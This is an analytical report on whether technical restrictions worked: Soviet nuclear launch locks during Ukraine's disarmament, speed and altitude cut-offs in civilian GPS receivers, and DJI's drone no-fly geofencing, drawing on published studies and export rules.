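The tactical weapons left Ukraine first. They were the easiest to carry off and, as far as outsiders know, the least securely locked. In December 1991 the former Soviet republics had agreed that these weapons would go to Russia by July 1992 for dismantling. Kravchuk, the Ukrainian president, halted the transfer in February 1992, complaining that Ukraine could not verify their destruction. He let it resume in April, and the last weapons had gone by early May.

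### Who could order a launch

The December 1991 agreements put all strategic weapons under a joint command of the new Commonwealth of Independent States, led by Marshal Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, the last Soviet defence minister. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, and Shaposhnikov had the authority to launch. The leaders of Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, the four republics with strategic weapons, were supposed to decide together on any use, over a special telephone line linking them to Shaposhnikov.

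The telephone scheme was a rule that the Russian president could have ignored, because no device in the missiles required Ukraine's agreement before launch. Yeltsin allegedly signed a secret decree that let him order a strike in an emergency without consulting the others. The evidence for the decree is a remark that Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, made to the French foreign minister in January 1992. According to De Andreis and Calogero, the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also asked for a technical "key" to the weapons on their territory but did not get one. The joint command lasted only until June 1993. Russia's defence minister, Pavel Grachev, argued that the Commonwealth was not a state and could have no right to control nuclear weapons.

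Ukraine's main technical request was for its own lock to stop Moscow from firing. Kravchuk asked why Ukrainians should suffer retaliation for a launch that someone else had decided on. On 2 April 1992 he and his Defence Council met the heads of the country's missile and nuclear institutes. Yakiv Aizenberg, who directed the Kharkiv missile-guidance design firm Khartron, confirmed that nobody could build the "blocking button" Ukraine wanted into the command system without Russian consent.

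By September Kravchuk had a substitute. He told a British newspaper that he and General Mikhtyuk, who commanded the missile army in Ukraine, would exchange codes before any launch. Sinovets and Budjeryn find no sign that this arrangement included a device that could stop a missile. It relied on the general's loyalty and his willingness to consult Kravchuk if Moscow ordered a launch. De Andreis and Calogero point out that the republics could have prevented a launch simply by parking a truck on the roof of a silo.

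### Was the Soviet barrier a warhead lock?

Launching a Soviet land-based missile took two kinds of code, the first of which gave permission. According to De Andreis and Calogero, who draw on Blair, the president and the defence minister each sent part of this code to an electronic device, which checked and joined the parts. Another device added the permission of the chief of the general staff, and the result went to the commanders of the strategic forces.

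Launch crews did not normally hold the second code, which enabled the missiles, and could not physically fire them without it. Blair described it in the early 1990s as a 12-digit key. A crew had three tries before the system locked them out, and the block came back on by itself after a set time. An unauthorised launch attempt from a control centre registered automatically at a command post near Moscow, which could deactivate the missiles. The leadership could also bypass the crews and fire land-based missiles directly. Budjeryn adds that long underground cables ran from the missile force to Moscow, so nobody could simply divide the system along the new borders.

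Accounts conflict on whether any of this amounted to a PAL:

- Reed writes that the United States offered the Soviet Union its PAL technology as early as 1971 and that the Soviets were not interested. They never had PALs, in his account, and relied on "people watching people who watched still other people".
- Anatoly Gribkov, a former Soviet general, implied that the Soviet Union did at some point have technical controls.
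- De Andreis and Calogero report a belief that PALs covered every category of Soviet strategic weapon. They add that on ballistic missiles the code enabled the launch, while the warhead armed itself only when a sensor registered the acceleration of lift-off.
- The Russian analyst Alexander Pikayev considered a scheme in which Ukraine would overcome the blocking devices of warheads already removed from their missiles. This assumes that the warheads had locks of their own.

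Some of the disagreement probably comes from dates, since the system for giving permission came into service in the early 1980s, a decade after the refusal Reed describes. More of it comes from the word "PAL", which Western writers used for any coded block, wherever it was located. For the missiles, the best-documented barrier is a launch-authorisation system that uses a code to block launch. The acceleration sensor was a safety feature. Whether the warhead also contained a coded lock remains unsettled.

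The answer also varied from one weapon to another. De Andreis and Calogero and Sinovets and Budjeryn between them give this picture:

| Weapons in Ukraine | Warheads | Barrier to use |
|---|---|---|
| 130 SS-19 missiles | 780 | Codes from Moscow to unblock the launch; blocking devices largely Ukrainian-made |
| 46 SS-24 missiles | 460 | Codes from Moscow to unblock the launch; blocking devices Russian-made |
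| Cruise missiles for 44 bombers | About 500 to 1,068 | A coded lock, simpler than those on the big missiles; no target data; storage about a mile from the runway |
| Tactical weapons | About 2,600 to 2,883 | Mixed; some old warheads had an unreliable mechanical block or none |

The cruise missiles' locks came closest to the American pattern of a coded device on a weapon that a crew could carry off. Blair dismissed these locks as "just gimmicks designed to buy time", and Pikayev noted that a crew did not need codes from the national command to launch the missiles. By some accounts the Ukrainian Air Force already had effective custody of both the bombers and the missiles.

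### Six months or eighteen

Published estimates of how long Ukraine would have needed to gain operational control, the ability to use the weapons itself, range from 6 to 12 months up to 12 to 18 months. Sinovets and Budjeryn give a range of 6 to 18 months. They cite a 1993 paper by Martin DeWing for the Monterey Institute of International Studies and a 1993 article by William Kincade in *Arms Control Today*, but their footnote does not show which author gave which figure. Both works are analysts' estimates published while the missiles were still in Ukraine. Nobody has published the result of an actual attempt.

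Ukraine had unusual advantages for the job. The Pivdenmash factory in Dnipropetrovsk had built the SS-24s. Khartron, in Kharkiv, had made guidance systems for another large missile, the SS-18, and Monolit, also in Kharkiv, had made some of the devices that blocked unauthorised access to Soviet missiles. Blair thought the easiest course would be to fit the SS-24s with new Ukrainian-made guidance systems and blocking devices.

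The SS-24 could not hit nearby targets such as Moscow, because its minimum range was about 2,700 km by Blair's figure, or 2,000 km by De Andreis and Calogero's. The SS-19 had flown about 1,000 km in tests, roughly the distance to Moscow from its base at Khmelnytskyi in western Ukraine. But Russia had built the SS-19s, their liquid fuel was toxic and corrosive, and their service life would end in 1998.

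Retargeting the missiles was also a separate problem from firing them. De Andreis and Calogero judged it probably impossible without satellite data on the shape of the Earth, which Ukraine did not have. Some Soviet missiles also checked their course against the stars and blew themselves up if they strayed too far. If the missiles in Ukraine did this, anyone who replaced the guidance would have had to deal with it as well. Sinovets and Budjeryn agree that Ukraine would have needed its own satellites, but think Ukrainian industry could have supplied everything, given time and money.

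The cruise missiles had the weakest locks but the same targeting problem. The remaining option was to drop the warheads from aircraft as bombs, which De Andreis and Calogero call a convoluted route for a country that already had most of what it needed to build such bombs from scratch.

So Ukraine could plausibly have gotten some missiles to accept its orders in 6 to 18 months, but that is too short a time to create a force that could threaten Russia and stay in working order. The Russian military and the CIA reportedly detected Ukrainian attempts to interfere with the command system in 1993. Sinovets and Budjeryn find these reports hard to corroborate, and hard to distinguish from Russian efforts to raise the alarm and press Ukraine to disarm. These reports are the only public hint that anyone attacked the Soviet locks.

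### Why Ukraine gave the weapons up

The Soviet Union ended in December 1991, and Kravchuk signed the agreement that settled the weapons' fate on 14 January 1994. The missiles had by then been on Ukrainian territory for about 25 months, longer than the longest estimate of the time Ukraine needed to get past the locks. If the estimates were sound and Ukraine had begun work at the start, it would have got past the locks by then, so other factors must explain why it never did.

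Ukraine depended on Russia to maintain the warheads and the SS-19s, and Kravchuk warned that his country could become a hostage to its own missiles. Russia also depended on Ukraine's Pivdenmash to service missiles in Russia, and the head of Pivdenmash's design bureau suggested trading one service for the other. But the warheads would expire within five to ten years, and Ukraine had no factory to make replacements.

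Cost was another obstacle for Ukraine. In mid-1993 its space agency studied what it would take to build a new control and guidance system for the SS-24s, a uranium enrichment plant and a warhead factory, and judged all three feasible for about $3 billion. The foreign ministry calculated that once the warheads expired, reprocessing their fissile material would cost a further $400 to $500 million a year. Replacing the lock was only one part of this programme, and the economy was in a dire state.

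The United States and its allies also made clear that they expected the new states to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons. If Ukraine had kept the weapons, it could have faced isolation, sanctions and a cut in Russian fuel for the reactors that supplied about 30 per cent of its energy. Under the January 1994 agreement, Ukraine would give up the weapons in return for security assurances from Russia and the United States and compensation worth an estimated $1 billion, mostly as reactor fuel. In March the United States doubled its aid for economic reform and for disarmament to $350 million each.

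Sinovets and Budjeryn, though, put most weight on their finding that Ukraine's leaders never planned for a deterrent. They report that the April 1992 meeting dealt mainly with how to dismantle the missiles safely and on what terms, and only briefly with command and control. General Anatoliy Lopata, who was chief of the general staff, told them that nobody had ever asked his staff for options on taking operational control. Yuriy Kostenko, who led the parliamentary group reluctant to disarm, wanted to keep the SS-24s only until they wore out. The one prominent advocate of deterrence, General Volodymyr Tolubko, wanted to run the force jointly with Russia, the country most other Ukrainian politicians feared.

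These recollections come from interviews more than twenty years after the events, and many of the files remain classified, but they match what Ukraine did. The two scholars argue that India, Pakistan and North Korea began with less and built weapons despite poverty and foreign pressure. On this view, neither the lock nor the cost fully explains why Ukraine gave up the weapons, because a determined government would have found the money and bypassed the lock.

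The command system may have helped produce that lack of interest. Ukraine's parliament had declared in 1990, before independence, that the country would not accept, make or acquire nuclear weapons. Volodymyr Vassylenko, who wrote the clause, later explained that technology and control systems tied any nuclear force in Ukraine to Russia's, so a nuclear Ukraine could not be fully independent. Because Moscow held the launch codes, the weapons looked like a reason for Russian officers to stay, whether or not the locks could withstand an attempt to break them.

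Physical possession of the missiles still gave Ukraine leverage. Without Ukrainian cooperation, inspectors could not verify the arms treaty and Russia could not collect the missiles. Ukraine used this leverage to become a full party to the treaty and to bargain for compensation and security assurances.

No public case shows a capable state attacking a weapon fitted with a modern PAL, so the specialists' confidence in the later American designs remains publicly untested. In 1976, before most of those designs were in service, the American admiral Gerald Miller made a more modest claim, telling Congress that PALs existed "to reduce the probability of an unauthorized nuclear detonation".

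## Did speed and altitude limits keep civilian GPS receivers out of missiles?

Many civilian satellite navigation receivers stop reporting their position when they move faster than about 1,000 knots (515 m/s) or climb above about 18,000 metres. These limits were meant to stop anyone from guiding a ballistic missile with a cheap commercial part. Hobbyists call them "CoCom limits", after a Cold War committee that coordinated Western export controls. Unlike the few thousand nuclear weapons that carry locks, which soldiers guard, civilian receivers sit unguarded in the phones, cars and boats of billions of people.

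### How a receiver works out its speed and height

Each satellite of the American Global Positioning System (GPS) broadcasts the time and its orbit. The receiver calculates its distance to the satellite from the signal's delay. But the receiver's clock is cheap, and an error of a millionth of a second throws the distance off by 300 metres. Weeden (2025), a space-policy analyst at the Aerospace Corporation, explains that the receiver therefore needs at least four satellites to solve for its three coordinates and its clock error.

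The firmware converts the coordinates into a height above a model of the Earth's surface. It can calculate speed by comparing successive positions, but it gets a more precise figure from the Doppler shift, the change in a signal's frequency when the receiver moves. The main civilian signal has a wavelength of 19 cm, so each metre per second towards a satellite raises the received frequency by about 5 Hz.

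*COCOM GPS Tracking Limits*, a page by the GPS transponder seller Raveon, describes the cut-off in one receiver, the Trimble Copernicus. The receiver stops its output when its computed speed exceeds 1,000 knots or its computed altitude exceeds 18,000 metres, and it keeps resetting until neither is true. The firmware has to calculate speed and altitude before it can compare them with a threshold, so the limit withholds results that the receiver can already compute.

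High speed also makes it harder for a receiver without a built-in limit to track satellites. The satellites' motion shifts the frequency of their signals by up to about 5 kHz, and a missile flying at 1,700 m/s can add another 9 kHz. That shift alone may cause a receiver built for cars to lose the signals.

### What the law requires

US law controls the export of certain GPS receivers but does not require speed or altitude limits in any of them. Raveon's page incorrectly states that the US Department of Commerce requires such limits in all exportable GPS products, and many hobbyist accounts repeat the claim.

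CoCom could not have imposed a speed or altitude limit on GPS receivers. It was an informal forum associated with NATO, set up in 1949, with 17 members by 1991. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), it decided by consensus, and its members applied the agreed controls through their own national systems. Also in 1991, the US government distinguished more clearly between military receivers, which it treated as munitions, and civilian ones, which makers could export freely. CoCom dissolved in 1994, but the limits are still known by its name.

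The old American threshold appears in the Export Administration Regulations' *Category 7* (2001). A receiver needed a munitions licence for export if its maker had designed it to produce results "above 60,000 feet altitude and at 1,000 knots velocity or greater". Deltek's *US Munitions List Category XV*, a software vendor's copy of the munitions list, has the same wording. The rule applied only when both conditions were met, but the Trimble receiver shuts down when either is, so its maker went further than the law required.

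An American customer could buy a receiver without the limit. In a post to an internet mailing list, Adamsc (1996) quoted a reader who had found a receiver rated to 60,000 feet and 1,000 nautical miles per hour. The small print on its specification sheet listed versions available "in the U.S." for up to 25,000 nautical miles per hour, or almost 13 km/s, which is faster than any satellite in Earth orbit.

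Since then the main international rule has come from the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an arrangement between supplier states that dates from 1987. The American rules changed in 2003, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2003) adopted changes that MTCR members had agreed in Warsaw and clarified which controls applied to satellite receivers. In the regime's technical annex, MTCR (2023), the threshold differs from the old one in several ways:

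| | Old American threshold | MTCR threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1,000 knots (515 m/s) | 600 m/s |
| Altitude | 60,000 feet (about 18,300 m) | None |
| What triggers control | Both together | Speed alone |
| Which receivers | Any GPS receiver designed to exceed both | Those designed or modified for airborne use |

The annex also covers any receiver designed or modified for missiles, whatever its speed. *U.S. Export Controls on GPS/GNSS Equipment*, a briefing by a Commerce Department official (Kim, 2022), lists the matching American entry as 7A105. Military receivers fall under the State Department's munitions list, while ordinary commercial receivers fall under a much looser entry, 7A994. The regime gives members "greater flexibility" over its second category of goods, which includes the controlled receivers, than over complete long-range missiles, according to its handbook (MTCR, 2017).

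Makers had a commercial reason to add the limit anyway, because a company could then sell one product almost everywhere without applying for licences. The export rule therefore put the limit even in devices that never left the country, and the firmware in many of them still uses the CoCom numbers rather than the current threshold.

### Which weapons are fast enough to meet the limit

A ballistic missile burns its engine for a short time and then coasts. On a flat Earth without air, the greatest range R for a burnout speed v is

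R = v²/g, so v = √(gR),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². For a range of 300 km, v is about 1,700 m/s, more than three times the limit. If the engine burns for a minute at steady acceleration, the missile passes 515 m/s after about 18 seconds, with 70 per cent of the burn still to come. It then stays too fast for the receiver until the air slows it near the target. Even at the top of its arc, 75 km up, it is moving at about 1,200 m/s. By the same formula, a rocket that never exceeds 515 m/s can reach only about 27 km.

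| Vehicle | Typical speed | Does it meet the 515 m/s limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Propeller-driven attack drone | 50 m/s | Never |
| Subsonic cruise missile | About 250 m/s | Never |
| Ballistic missile, 300 km range | 1,700 m/s | Within seconds of launch |
| Satellite in low orbit | About 7,700 m/s | Always |

A drone flying at 50 m/s takes five and a half hours to cover 1,000 km, and an ordinary GPS receiver works the whole way. Drones and cruise missiles also depend more on satellite navigation than ballistic missiles do. The alternative is inertial navigation, which uses gyroscopes and accelerometers to track movement since launch, and its errors grow with time. In a fairly cheap inertial system, whose gyroscopes drift by one degree an hour, the error exceeds that of 1990s civilian GPS after about two minutes.

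### How much a missile gains

A ballistic missile mainly needs a receiver to measure its speed accurately at burnout, when the engine stops. For a missile with a 300 km range, an error of 1 m/s at burnout moves the impact point by about 350 metres (2v/g for each m/s, where v is the burnout speed and g is gravitational acceleration). The best time to correct the error is just after burnout, but the missile is then close to its top speed, and a receiver with the speed limit would give no readings.

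The speed and altitude limits withheld a useful navigation aid, though its benefit to crude missiles was small. American analysts calculated in the mid-1990s that satellite navigation would make the Scud, a Soviet-designed missile that many states owned, about 20 per cent more accurate, and North Korea's No Dong about 25 per cent more accurate. Most of the error came from imprecise engine cut-off and buffeting on re-entry, which better position data would not correct.

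A more advanced missile with a 600 km range would gain far more. The analysts assumed that half of its shots would land within 600 metres of the target without satellite navigation, and found that civilian GPS would cut that distance to about 215 metres. But a state able to build such a missile could probably build its own receiver too. The states least able to get around the limit were mostly those whose missiles would have gained least from GPS.

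### What investigators found in recovered weapons

Investigators have taken apart many Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons in Ukraine. The Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, reported in 2022 that 27 Russian weapons and other military systems contained at least 450 kinds of foreign-made component, most of them from American companies. Investigators also found Swiss-made satellite-navigation modules in Russia's Orlan-10 reconnaissance drones, which cruise at about 30 m/s. Iran's Shahed-136 attack drone steers partly by satellite navigation and flies at about 50 m/s. Both drones fly too slowly to trigger the speed limit on a commercial receiver.

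Faster weapons used other equipment. Russian cruise missiles carried Russian-built satellite-navigation units containing Western chips. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons, examined a North Korean ballistic missile that hit Kharkiv in January 2024 and documented 290 foreign electronic parts, mostly in its navigation system. Judging by its published findings, these were components rather than finished commercial receivers. The speed limit is set in the firmware of a complete receiver, so a general-purpose chip doesn't have one.

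These examinations cover only wreckage that investigators could reach, and they provide little information about failed designs. They are good evidence that export controls did not keep Western electronics out of missiles, but they include no record of anyone defeating a CoCom limit.

### Receivers without a limit

A conventional receiver does most of its processing in a dedicated chip that runs the chip maker's firmware. In a software-defined receiver, a simple radio circuit digitises the signal and a program on an ordinary processor does the rest, so whoever writes the program decides whether to include a speed or altitude cut-off. The United States publishes the format of the civilian signals so that companies can build receivers, and by the early 2010s free programs and textbooks showed how to do the whole calculation.

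The MTCR annex controls software specially designed for the use of the receivers it covers, but the regime exempts software in the public domain. A program that anyone may copy is also hard to control through export licences. A team needs skill to make such a program work under a missile's acceleration, but it also needs skill to build the rest of the missile.

The number of suppliers also grew. Russia's GLONASS, Europe's Galileo and China's BeiDou all broadcast free civilian signals, and Weeden notes that many smartphones now receive all of them alongside GPS. The MTCR's definition covers receivers for any of these systems, so member states' export controls apply whichever constellation a receiver uses. China, Iran and North Korea are outside the regime. Russia is a member, but the regime restricts exports and does not stop members from equipping their own missiles.

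### Balloons and small satellites

The limit reliably stops some people with no interest in missiles, such as amateur balloonists. Their weather balloons often reach 30 km before they burst. At a typical climb of 5 m/s, a balloon passes 18 km after an hour, and a receiver that cuts out on altitude alone gives no position for the remaining 40 minutes of the ascent. Balloons drift far slower than 515 m/s, so the old American rule never required a licence for a receiver that worked at that height and speed. The problem came from makers that chose the stricter altitude-only check. Balloonists learned to buy receivers that cut out only when both limits were exceeded, or that had a flight mode for high altitude.

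Small-satellite builders cannot solve the problem that way, because a satellite in low orbit travels at about 15 times the speed limit. They need a receiver without the limit, which usually means buying from a specialist supplier, paying more and completing export paperwork. American rules have eased part of this burden. Kim explains that receivers for spacecraft fall under an entry that allows export to 37 allies without a license, subject to the terms of an exception.

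Related controls also affect the safety of ordinary users. Weeden writes that American export rules restrict the sale of commercial receivers with well-known protections against the jamming and false signals that now disrupt many airline flights.

### Degrading the signal instead

Until 2000 the United States military also limited civilian GPS by adding a random error to the public signal, a practice called Selective Availability. Civilian positions were accurate to about 100 metres, against 20 metres or better for the military code, according to RAND's *A Policy Direction for the Global Positioning System*. The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) reported measured accuracy of 5 to 10 metres with the error turned off.

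Nobody could remove this limit by altering a receiver, since the supplier controlled the satellites. But every receiver in an area got almost the same error, so a station at a precisely known position could measure the error and broadcast a correction to nearby receivers. This method, called differential GPS, gave commercial users accuracy of about a metre in places that had a station. Companies sold corrections, and other parts of the government in effect gave them away. The Coast Guard ran a free network, and the Department of Transportation started a programme to broadcast corrections from satellites. Weeden describes this as one federal agency running a programme to undo another's.

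The error also affected American troops. In the 1991 Gulf War the military was short of its own receivers and bought commercial ones, so it turned Selective Availability off. The policy encouraged foreign governments to look for alternatives to GPS. A study ordered by Congress, reported by the journalist Ramon Lopez, found that Selective Availability sustained foreign doubts about relying on GPS. GLONASS did not degrade its signal in this way.

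In March 1996 the Clinton administration decided to stop adding error to civilian GPS signals within ten years, which gave the military time to develop ways of denying GPS to an enemy locally. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GPS in Peace and War*, a RAND study had already concluded that withholding the most accurate signals was no longer enough. The military stopped adding the error in May 2000, nearly six years ahead of the deadline.

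Selective Availability had been most effective against slow weapons, which the speed limit did not stop. It barely affected a Scud, because it disturbed the measured speed by only about 0.3 m/s, but its 100-metre position error made a cruise missile with a conventional warhead likely to miss a single building. After Selective Availability ended in May 2000, the builder of a slow missile or drone could get accuracy of about ten metres from an ordinary receiver, without a correction station.

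### What the limit delayed

The speed limit probably had the most effect in the 1990s, when receivers were still specialised hardware and few companies outside the United States, Europe and Japan made good ones. A missile programme that wanted a receiver that worked above the limit had to apply for a licence, buy through an intermediary or develop its own. Applying for a licence or using an intermediary gave governments a chance to notice. There is no public evidence that the limit stalled any missile programme, so any estimate of the delay would be a guess.

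Once cheap software receivers were available, the limits did little to stop any buyer with competent engineers. The threshold also never covered slow weapons. It was meant for ballistic missiles, and long-range attack drones built from commercial parts became common only decades later. Lowering the limit to catch a drone flying at 50 m/s would also have disabled receivers in fast trains and in airliners, which fly at about 250 m/s.

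## Did manufacturers' no-fly zones keep drones out of restricted airspace?

A geofence can stop a small drone, which flies too slowly for a speed limit to stop it. In 2013 the Chinese company DJI began using a geofence to keep its drones away from airports, though no law required it. DJI has an estimated 70 to 90 per cent of the consumer market, so its geofence affected most small drones. The company began to withdraw the geofence in Europe in January 2024 and withdrew it in the United States on 13 January 2025.

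### How DJI's geofence worked

The system ran through the same steps on every flight:

1. The drone calculated its position from GPS and other satellite signals.
2. The software compared that position with a stored map of zones around airports, prisons, nuclear power plants and similar sites.
3. On the ground inside a blocked zone, the drone would not take off. In the air, it slowed down at the boundary and hovered.
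4. If a drone got inside anyway, it landed automatically, and the pilot could only steer it sideways on the way down.
5. A pilot with a legitimate reason to fly there could ask for the zone to be unlocked.

The details of the boundary come from DJI's own description, as quoted in Hunterbrook Media's *CHINA’S DJI, WORLD’S LARGEST DRONE MANUFACTURER, NO LONGER BLOCKS FLIGHTS OVER AIRPORTS* (2025), from an outlet with an affiliated investment fund. How firmly the software resisted depended on the type of zone. Wallace, Kiernan and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Small UAS Operations and National Airspace System Interference Using AeroScope*, list four:

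| Zone | What the pilot met | How to fly there anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A message | Nothing further needed |
| Enhanced Warning | A message and a block | Dismiss the block in the app |
| Authorization | A message and a block | Unlock it with a verified DJI account |
| Restricted | A message and a refusal | Apply to DJI |

*Why Your Drone Can't Fly Near Airports Anymore* (Leswing, 2015) reports that pilots needed a phone number and a credit card to verify an account. This made them traceable but did not establish that they had permission to fly. DJI itself reviewed each request for the most sensitive sites, and it advertised unlocking codes within 30 minutes for professionals who applied online.

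The early zones around airports were circles. Outside the circle, a sloping ceiling began at 20 metres and rose at 15 degrees, so a drone could reach the American legal limit of 400 feet (122 metres) about 380 metres beyond the circle's edge. DJI later replaced the circles with a "bow tie". The strictest rules applied to a rectangle 1.2 km wide around each runway and to the flight paths at both ends. Looser rules applied to an oval reaching 6 km from the runway. The new shape protected the places where aircraft fly and opened up land on either side of the runway.

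Geofencing needs a current map and a reliable position, as *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2021) points out. For temporary restrictions, such as those over wildfires, the map was the weak point. Geofencing could not keep a drone out of a zone that officials had declared that morning unless the pilot had connected the drone to the internet before the flight.

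### From a block to a warning

DJI set its first no-fly zones when consumer drones were new and few countries had rules for them. In January 2015 a DJI Phantom crashed on the White House grounds, and the company responded by blocking flights in the Washington area. That August, the Department of Homeland Security issued an alert after drones flew close to airliners at New York's Kennedy Airport three days in a row. In November DJI announced a revised system that included live data on temporary restrictions and let verified users unlock some zones.

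Senator Chuck Schumer had meanwhile introduced a bill to require geofencing in every drone sold in America. The bill stalled, and a lawyer whom Leswing interviewed thought the industry might be trying to head off harsher legislation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, told Hunterbrook that it does not require geofencing, so DJI could remove the block without anyone's consent.

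DJI began removing its flight blocks in the UK and nine other European countries. It removed most of the blocks there, along with its own zone map, according to *DJI Removes Majority Of Its Drone Geofencing Restrictions*, an article by the drone dealer heliguy. DJI (2024) tied the change to European rules that, from January 2024, required manufacturers to let users download the official zone maps of national aviation authorities. As DJI described them, the rules did not require it to stop blocking flights.

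In the United States, DJI (2025) replaced its map with FAA data and turned every Restricted Zone into an Enhanced Warning Zone. The app now shows an alert, and the pilot decides whether to continue. Owners received the change by connecting the app to the internet and clicking "Update", so drones whose owners ignored the prompt presumably kept the old restrictions.

### DJI's reasons and the critics'

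DJI gave its reasons in a second post that week. Pilots could get instant approval to fly near many airports through the FAA's automated system, LAANC, but then had to apply to DJI and wait for a manual review. DJI called these delays unacceptable for public safety agencies doing lifesaving work. Its map also followed an international standard for airport airspace that did not always match the FAA's, so pilots could not tell which was correct. Regulators had made the operator responsible for each flight and, in more than ten years, had not made geofencing compulsory.

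DJI's remaining argument was that Remote ID gave the authorities the tools to enforce the rules themselves. Remote ID makes a drone broadcast its identity and position by radio during flight, and the American requirement for it took effect in early 2024.

Independent sources support the complaint about maps. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's safety notice *Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems (RPAS) Geo-Awareness* (2023) warned that errors in some manufacturers' built-in maps had contributed to pilots unknowingly flying in restricted airspace. In Poland, benchmark.pl's *Drony DJI z nową funkcją w Europie. Współpraca z EASA* describes the opposite error, in which drones would not take off in places outside any official zone. DJI could have fixed both problems by switching to official maps while keeping the block. It could also have dealt with the delays by unlocking drones automatically once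 the FAA had approved a flight.

Critics argued that Remote ID serves a different purpose from geofencing. It can help police find a pilot, but only after the drone is in the air. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) notes that owners can switch it off on drones under 250 grams, which the old geofence had covered. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, wrote that there was "substantial evidence" that automatic geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety. Commercial UAV News' *Dedrone’s Mary-Lou Smulders Discusses the Impact of DJI’s Geofencing Decision* reports that an executive at DroneShield, which sells counter-drone equipment and stood to gain from more incidents, was certain that incidents would increase.

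A few days before the change, a DJI drone hit an aircraft fighting the Palisades fire over Los Angeles and damaged its wing. The collision is weak evidence for the many critics who cited it, because the geofence was still in force that day. Moore also found, in *DJI replaces geofences with advisories*, that the aircraft's path seemed to have stayed outside the temporary restrictions. If so, even an accurate map of those zones would not have stopped the drone.

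The timing also drew suspicion, because ten days earlier the Commerce Department had issued a notice that could lead to a ban on DJI's drones. DJI denied any political motive and said it had planned the American change for months. The European rollout a year earlier supports its account. RNT Foundation complained in *DJI removes drone geofencing in U.S. endangering us all* (2025) that one update from a Chinese company had changed where most American consumer drones would fly. That complaint holds whatever DJI's motive, because American authorities had come to depend on a limit that they did not control and that its supplier could remove.

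### Where things stand in late 2026

DJI has not restored the block in the United States, and Europe's official framework uses warnings. Since January 2026, DJI's drones with a European class label have used only official zone maps, and DJI has deleted its older map data, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA and DJI collaborate to improve awareness*. A European standard published in 2026 covers a function that warns pilots who are about to cross a boundary and treats geofencing as optional, according to iTeh Standards' *Aerospace series*.

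The American government has also moved to ban Chinese-made drones, but a ban on sales does not restore geofencing to drones that people already own. Techdirt, a blog opposed to the policy, was still reporting problems with it in July 2026.

For those drones, the authorities now rely on finding and punishing pilots. During this summer's football World Cup, police across the United States seized drones and arrested pilots. Skores (2026) reports in *Drone seizures and arrests for flying too close to World Cup events* that a 26-year-old Texan who was trying to film a church in Houston faces charges for allegedly flying too close to an event. DJI's system used to block flights in temporary zones around major events, and would probably have stopped him if he was flying a DJI drone with an up-to-date map.

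### Did the block prevent mistakes?

The most direct evidence comes from Tampa, Florida, where Wallace and colleagues ran an AeroScope on the roof of a commercial building for 19 days in February and March 2018. The AeroScope is a DJI receiver that picks up the radio link between a DJI drone and its controller and reads the position of both. After the team removed records with no location and some recorded elsewhere, 258 detections of 77 drones remained.

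None of the 258 was in a Restricted Zone, and two were in Authorization Zones. Half, 129, were in Enhanced Warning Zones, where the pilot only had to dismiss a message. About 88 per cent were in at least one Warning Zone. The researchers concluded that geofencing works only if it restricts the flight in some way.

Those results are consistent with a working block, but they do not show how many flights it stopped, because the team had no estimate of how many pilots would have flown in the Restricted Zones without it. The sample is also small. Even if the 77 drones were a random sample, finding none in those zones would be compatible with up to about 4 per cent of drones entering them. The 50 records without a location could have come from anywhere, and the receiver could not detect other makers' drones.

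The comparison between zone types matters more now than it did in 2018, because the American update moved sites such as airports and power plants from the type of zone with no detected flights to Enhanced Warning Zones, which had half of them. The comparison still needs some caution, because Enhanced Warning Zones covered large areas where people live, and many of the flights there may have been legal. Pilots might also be more likely to heed a warning beside a runway than in a suburban garden several kilometres away.

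A companion study at Daytona Beach, Florida, had less favourable results for DJI's geofence. It found several drones within a nautical mile of the international airport. *Study finds drones flying into danger*, published by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, reports that the geofence may have stopped two of them. Other flights took place in a zone that DJI should have unlocked only for pilots with FAA authorisation, but Ryan Wallace, the lead researcher, could not tell whether those pilots had it. Werfelman (2018) reports that nearly 97 per cent of the flights in this study were within five miles of an airport, which probably reflects how close together Florida's airports are more than how pilots behave.

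A larger study, ASSURE's *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025), shows how much flying near airports the block never touched. ASSURE is a group of universities that does research for the FAA. Its team put Remote ID receivers near several airports from November 2023 to November 2024, while DJI's American geofence was still in force. At three of the airports the team compared flights inside the FAA's mapped zones with LAANC approvals:

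| Airport | Flights in the mapped zones | Share matching a LAANC approval |
|---|---|---|
| Columbus, Indiana | 409 | 19% |
| Daytona Beach, Florida | 335 | 53% |
| Terre Haute, Indiana | 376 | 32% |

The remaining flights were not necessarily illegal, because the FAA also gives permission in other ways that the team could not check. But 48 per cent of flights at Daytona Beach and 26 per cent at Terre Haute exceeded the FAA's mapped height limit for their location. DJI's strictest blocks covered runways and their approaches, while controlled airspace extends much further. DJI's built-in height limit was 500 metres, about four times the 122 metres that American rules normally allow.

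Drones flew even in temporary zones set up to protect important visitors. On 24 July 2024 the FAA closed part of the airspace over Indianapolis to drones for about two and a half hours, and ASSURE's receivers detected two DJI drones flying inside it, with some of the activity within 200 metres of the protected site. The researchers suspected that one drone belonged to the police, but they were less comfortable about the other, which was poorly placed to view the site.

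### Counting incidents before and after

No good before-and-after study of the American change appears to have been published. ASSURE's report warns that the end of geofencing raises safety concerns, but it cannot measure the effect because its data stop two months before the change. The data do provide a baseline, and a team could complete the comparison by putting receivers back at the same airports. DJI says there was "no evidence of increased risk" after the European change, but its post gives no figures.

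Raw counts of sightings cannot replace such a study. Pilots of crewed aircraft reported an average of 147 drones a month to the FAA in 2016 and 188 a month in the first nine months of 2017, a 28 per cent increase while DJI's block was fully in force. The number of drones was growing quickly, so the rise does not mean that the block was failing. A rise after January 2025 would be equally hard to interpret, because the months just before the change included a wave of supposed drone sightings over New Jersey, many of which turned out to be ordinary aircraft.

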